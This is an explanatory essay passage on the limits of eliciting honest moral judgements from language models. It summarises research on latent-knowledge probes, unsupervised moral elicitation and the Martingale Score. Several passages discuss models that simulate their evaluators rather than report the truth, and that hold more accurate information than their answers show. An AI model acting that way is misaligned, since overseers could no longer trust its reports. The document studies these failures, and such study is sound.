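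In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that feedback on a model's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if all of the feedback is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training situations, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, and the model can learn their pattern, any model that gets the best possible score in every situation will simulate the evaluator.

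If this holds for morality, raters in 1750 who approved of slavery would have trained a capable model to approve of it too. The proof concerns questions that have a definite answer, so it applies to moral questions only if they have one. It also covers only training that treats equally capable models alike, so a method that examined a model's internal workings might be able to favour an honest one.

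### A search for consistent answers

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search. It looks for a signal inside the model that behaves as truth should, in that a claim and its denial can't both be true. The steps are as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
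2. Run both versions through the model and record its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes the text.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for "no", so that the word itself no longer stands out.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations into a probability that the version is true.

The probe never sees a correct answer. Training adjusts it to make this penalty as small as possible:

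penalty = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the probabilities add up to 1.1, and the penalty is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, they add up to 1, but the penalty is 0.25 because the probe favors neither answer. Only a probe that gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other has no penalty.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct answers. In one model, examples with wrong answers reduced the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe stayed above 80%. The model seemed to contain more accurate information than its answers showed. But the penalty doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the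 probe both ways and kept the better result.

All their questions had well-defined answers, and there is a more basic reason to doubt the method would find moral truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any property that sorts questions into two groups can have a penalty of zero. One such property is whether most people in 2100 will answer "yes". A probe that gave 1 to the future majority's answer and 0 to the opposite answer would be perfectly consistent and confident, but it would only forecast opinion.

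The problem also arose in practice. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes often detected the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. But they expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, since this helps with predicting text, and a probe could learn to predict any of those groups' beliefs as it did Alice's opinion.

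Newer methods have similar trouble. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements that they could sort either by accuracy or by left-right leaning. Most methods detected political leaning well and accuracy poorly, even when the prompt specified accuracy.

They also combined solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about what ought to happen. They wanted confident scores for the maths and middling ones for the political claims, but no method achieved this reliably. By this standard, confidence about the political claims is a fault, but someone who thinks some moral questions have clear answers could reasonably want a confident score for those.

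Finding the part of a model that handles morality may not be possible either. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed to moral judgements in 14 models. Removing these heads eliminated a fifth to a quarter of the models' measured preferences, but the effect was at least as large for other kinds of norm. The heads seemed to be part of a general system for evaluating things, so a component that responds to cruelty may not be specific to morality.

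### Moral values without human labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tried to get moral judgements from four models without showing them any correct answers. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization, starts by labelling a few moral claims "true" or "false" at random, then adds and revises labels. It removes contradictions and usually keeps a change only if the model can then predict each label more confidently from all the others.

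On 2,024 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. This was better than asking chatbot versions of the same models. On everyday moral judgements from another benchmark, the method raised one small model's accuracy from 67% to 96%. On questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, the same model's accuracy rose only from 49% to 60%.

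Accuracy here means agreement with people. The Norm Bank contains about 1.7 million judgements from crowdworkers, and its creators present it as a record of what those people think, not as a standard of right and wrong, so a perfect human simulator would score 100%. The algorithm received no human labels, but the models had already been trained on an enormous number of human opinions. The algorithm may also be well suited to finding majority opinion, since knowing how most people answer some moral questions often makes it possible to predict how they answer others.

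The researchers also tested whether models affirm human rights for 213 social groups. Errors fell from 12.0% in the original models to 4.1% with the new method. Some statements describe how things are, such as the claim that a group is equal before the law, and others describe how things should be. Models made fewer errors on the "should" statements. Denying that a group is equal before the law could be a sign of bias, which is how the benchmark scores it, but a model that denies this of homeless people may just be describing how courts treat them.

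Repeating the experiment on a model trained only on old texts would be more revealing. If internal coherence maximization drew approval of slavery out of a model trained on texts up to 1750, that would suggest the method recovers the opinions in the training text. Condemnation of slavery would be a much more interesting result to explain.

### How a model changes its mind

If a model's verdict rests on reasons, thinking through those reasons should sometimes weaken the verdict. One way to check is to test whether the model's beliefs have the martingale property, which means that its first opinion does not predict how they will change on average.

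To measure this, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model estimate from the text how strongly the first one believed a claim, before and after a step of reasoning. They then fitted a line across many questions:

change in belief = *M* × (belief before) + constant

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% in three claims and ends with 14%, 50% and 86%. The changes are −6, 0 and +6 points, so *M* is 0.2. The positive score means the model tended to become more convinced of whatever it already favoured.

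The researchers tested six models with three kinds of instructions on three kinds of questions. When a model reasoned step by step on its own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions from an online forum where people invite others to change their views. Many of the forum questions were about values. Telling the models to challenge their own beliefs reduced the average score on forecasting questions but didn't clearly help on the forum questions.

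On forecasting questions, where the answers later became known, higher scores went with less accurate predictions. He and colleagues couldn't show the same for decisions about accepting scientific papers, and the forum questions have no answer key. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 4, are also no longer recent. Some of the effect could be stylistic, if a model has already settled on an answer but opens cautiously and states it more firmly at the end.

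The Martingale Score can expose some bad reasoning, but it can't identify good reasoning, because a good score doesn't require moral insight. A bigot who never changes his mind gets a good score, exactly zero, because his belief never moves. A pure forecaster that looks up the predicted majority and repeats it would also score zero.

### An independent verdict can still be wrong

All five tests can provide evidence that a verdict doesn't depend on a forecast, but not that the verdict is true.

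A model might judge that pain matters only if the victim will remember it. It would then approve of operating on newborn babies without anaesthetic, which some surgeons did, or came close to doing, as late as the 1980s. No forecast of opinion would predict this verdict, and new polls wouldn't change it. If researchers described a society whose babies remember their operations, the model would judge the practice wrong there, so its verdicts would respond to facts that are relevant under its principle. They might even find the principle stored clearly inside the model when they probe it.

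The model would fail a divergent case about newborn babies, but only if the people who wrote the answer key had judged that case correctly. To do that, they would have had to decide for themselves whether pain that nobody remembers still matters.
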